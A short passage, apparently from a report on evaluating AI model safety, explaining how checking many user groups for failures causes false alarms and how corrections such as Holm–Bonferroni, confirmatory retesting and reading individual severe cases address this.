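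Checking many groups creates false alarms. If a developer compares 100 groups of 100 users, and every group has a true failure rate of 1%, there is an 84% chance that at least one group will show a rate of 4% or more. The standard remedy is to demand stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Grady and colleagues did this with the Holm–Bonferroni correction when they compared their five models in pairs. The correction multiplies the smallest of the ten p-values by ten, the next smallest by nine, and so on. When a group's test shows no failures, the developer also has to raise the upper bound on its failure rate from $3/n$ to about $7.6/n$ to be 95% confident about all 100 groups at once.

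Stricter standards also make it easier to miss real harm in a small group. A developer can use the first comparison only to decide which groups to investigate, then retest those groups with new data. If the suspected harm is a death or a psychotic episode, the developer should read the individual cases without waiting for the difference to become statistically significant.
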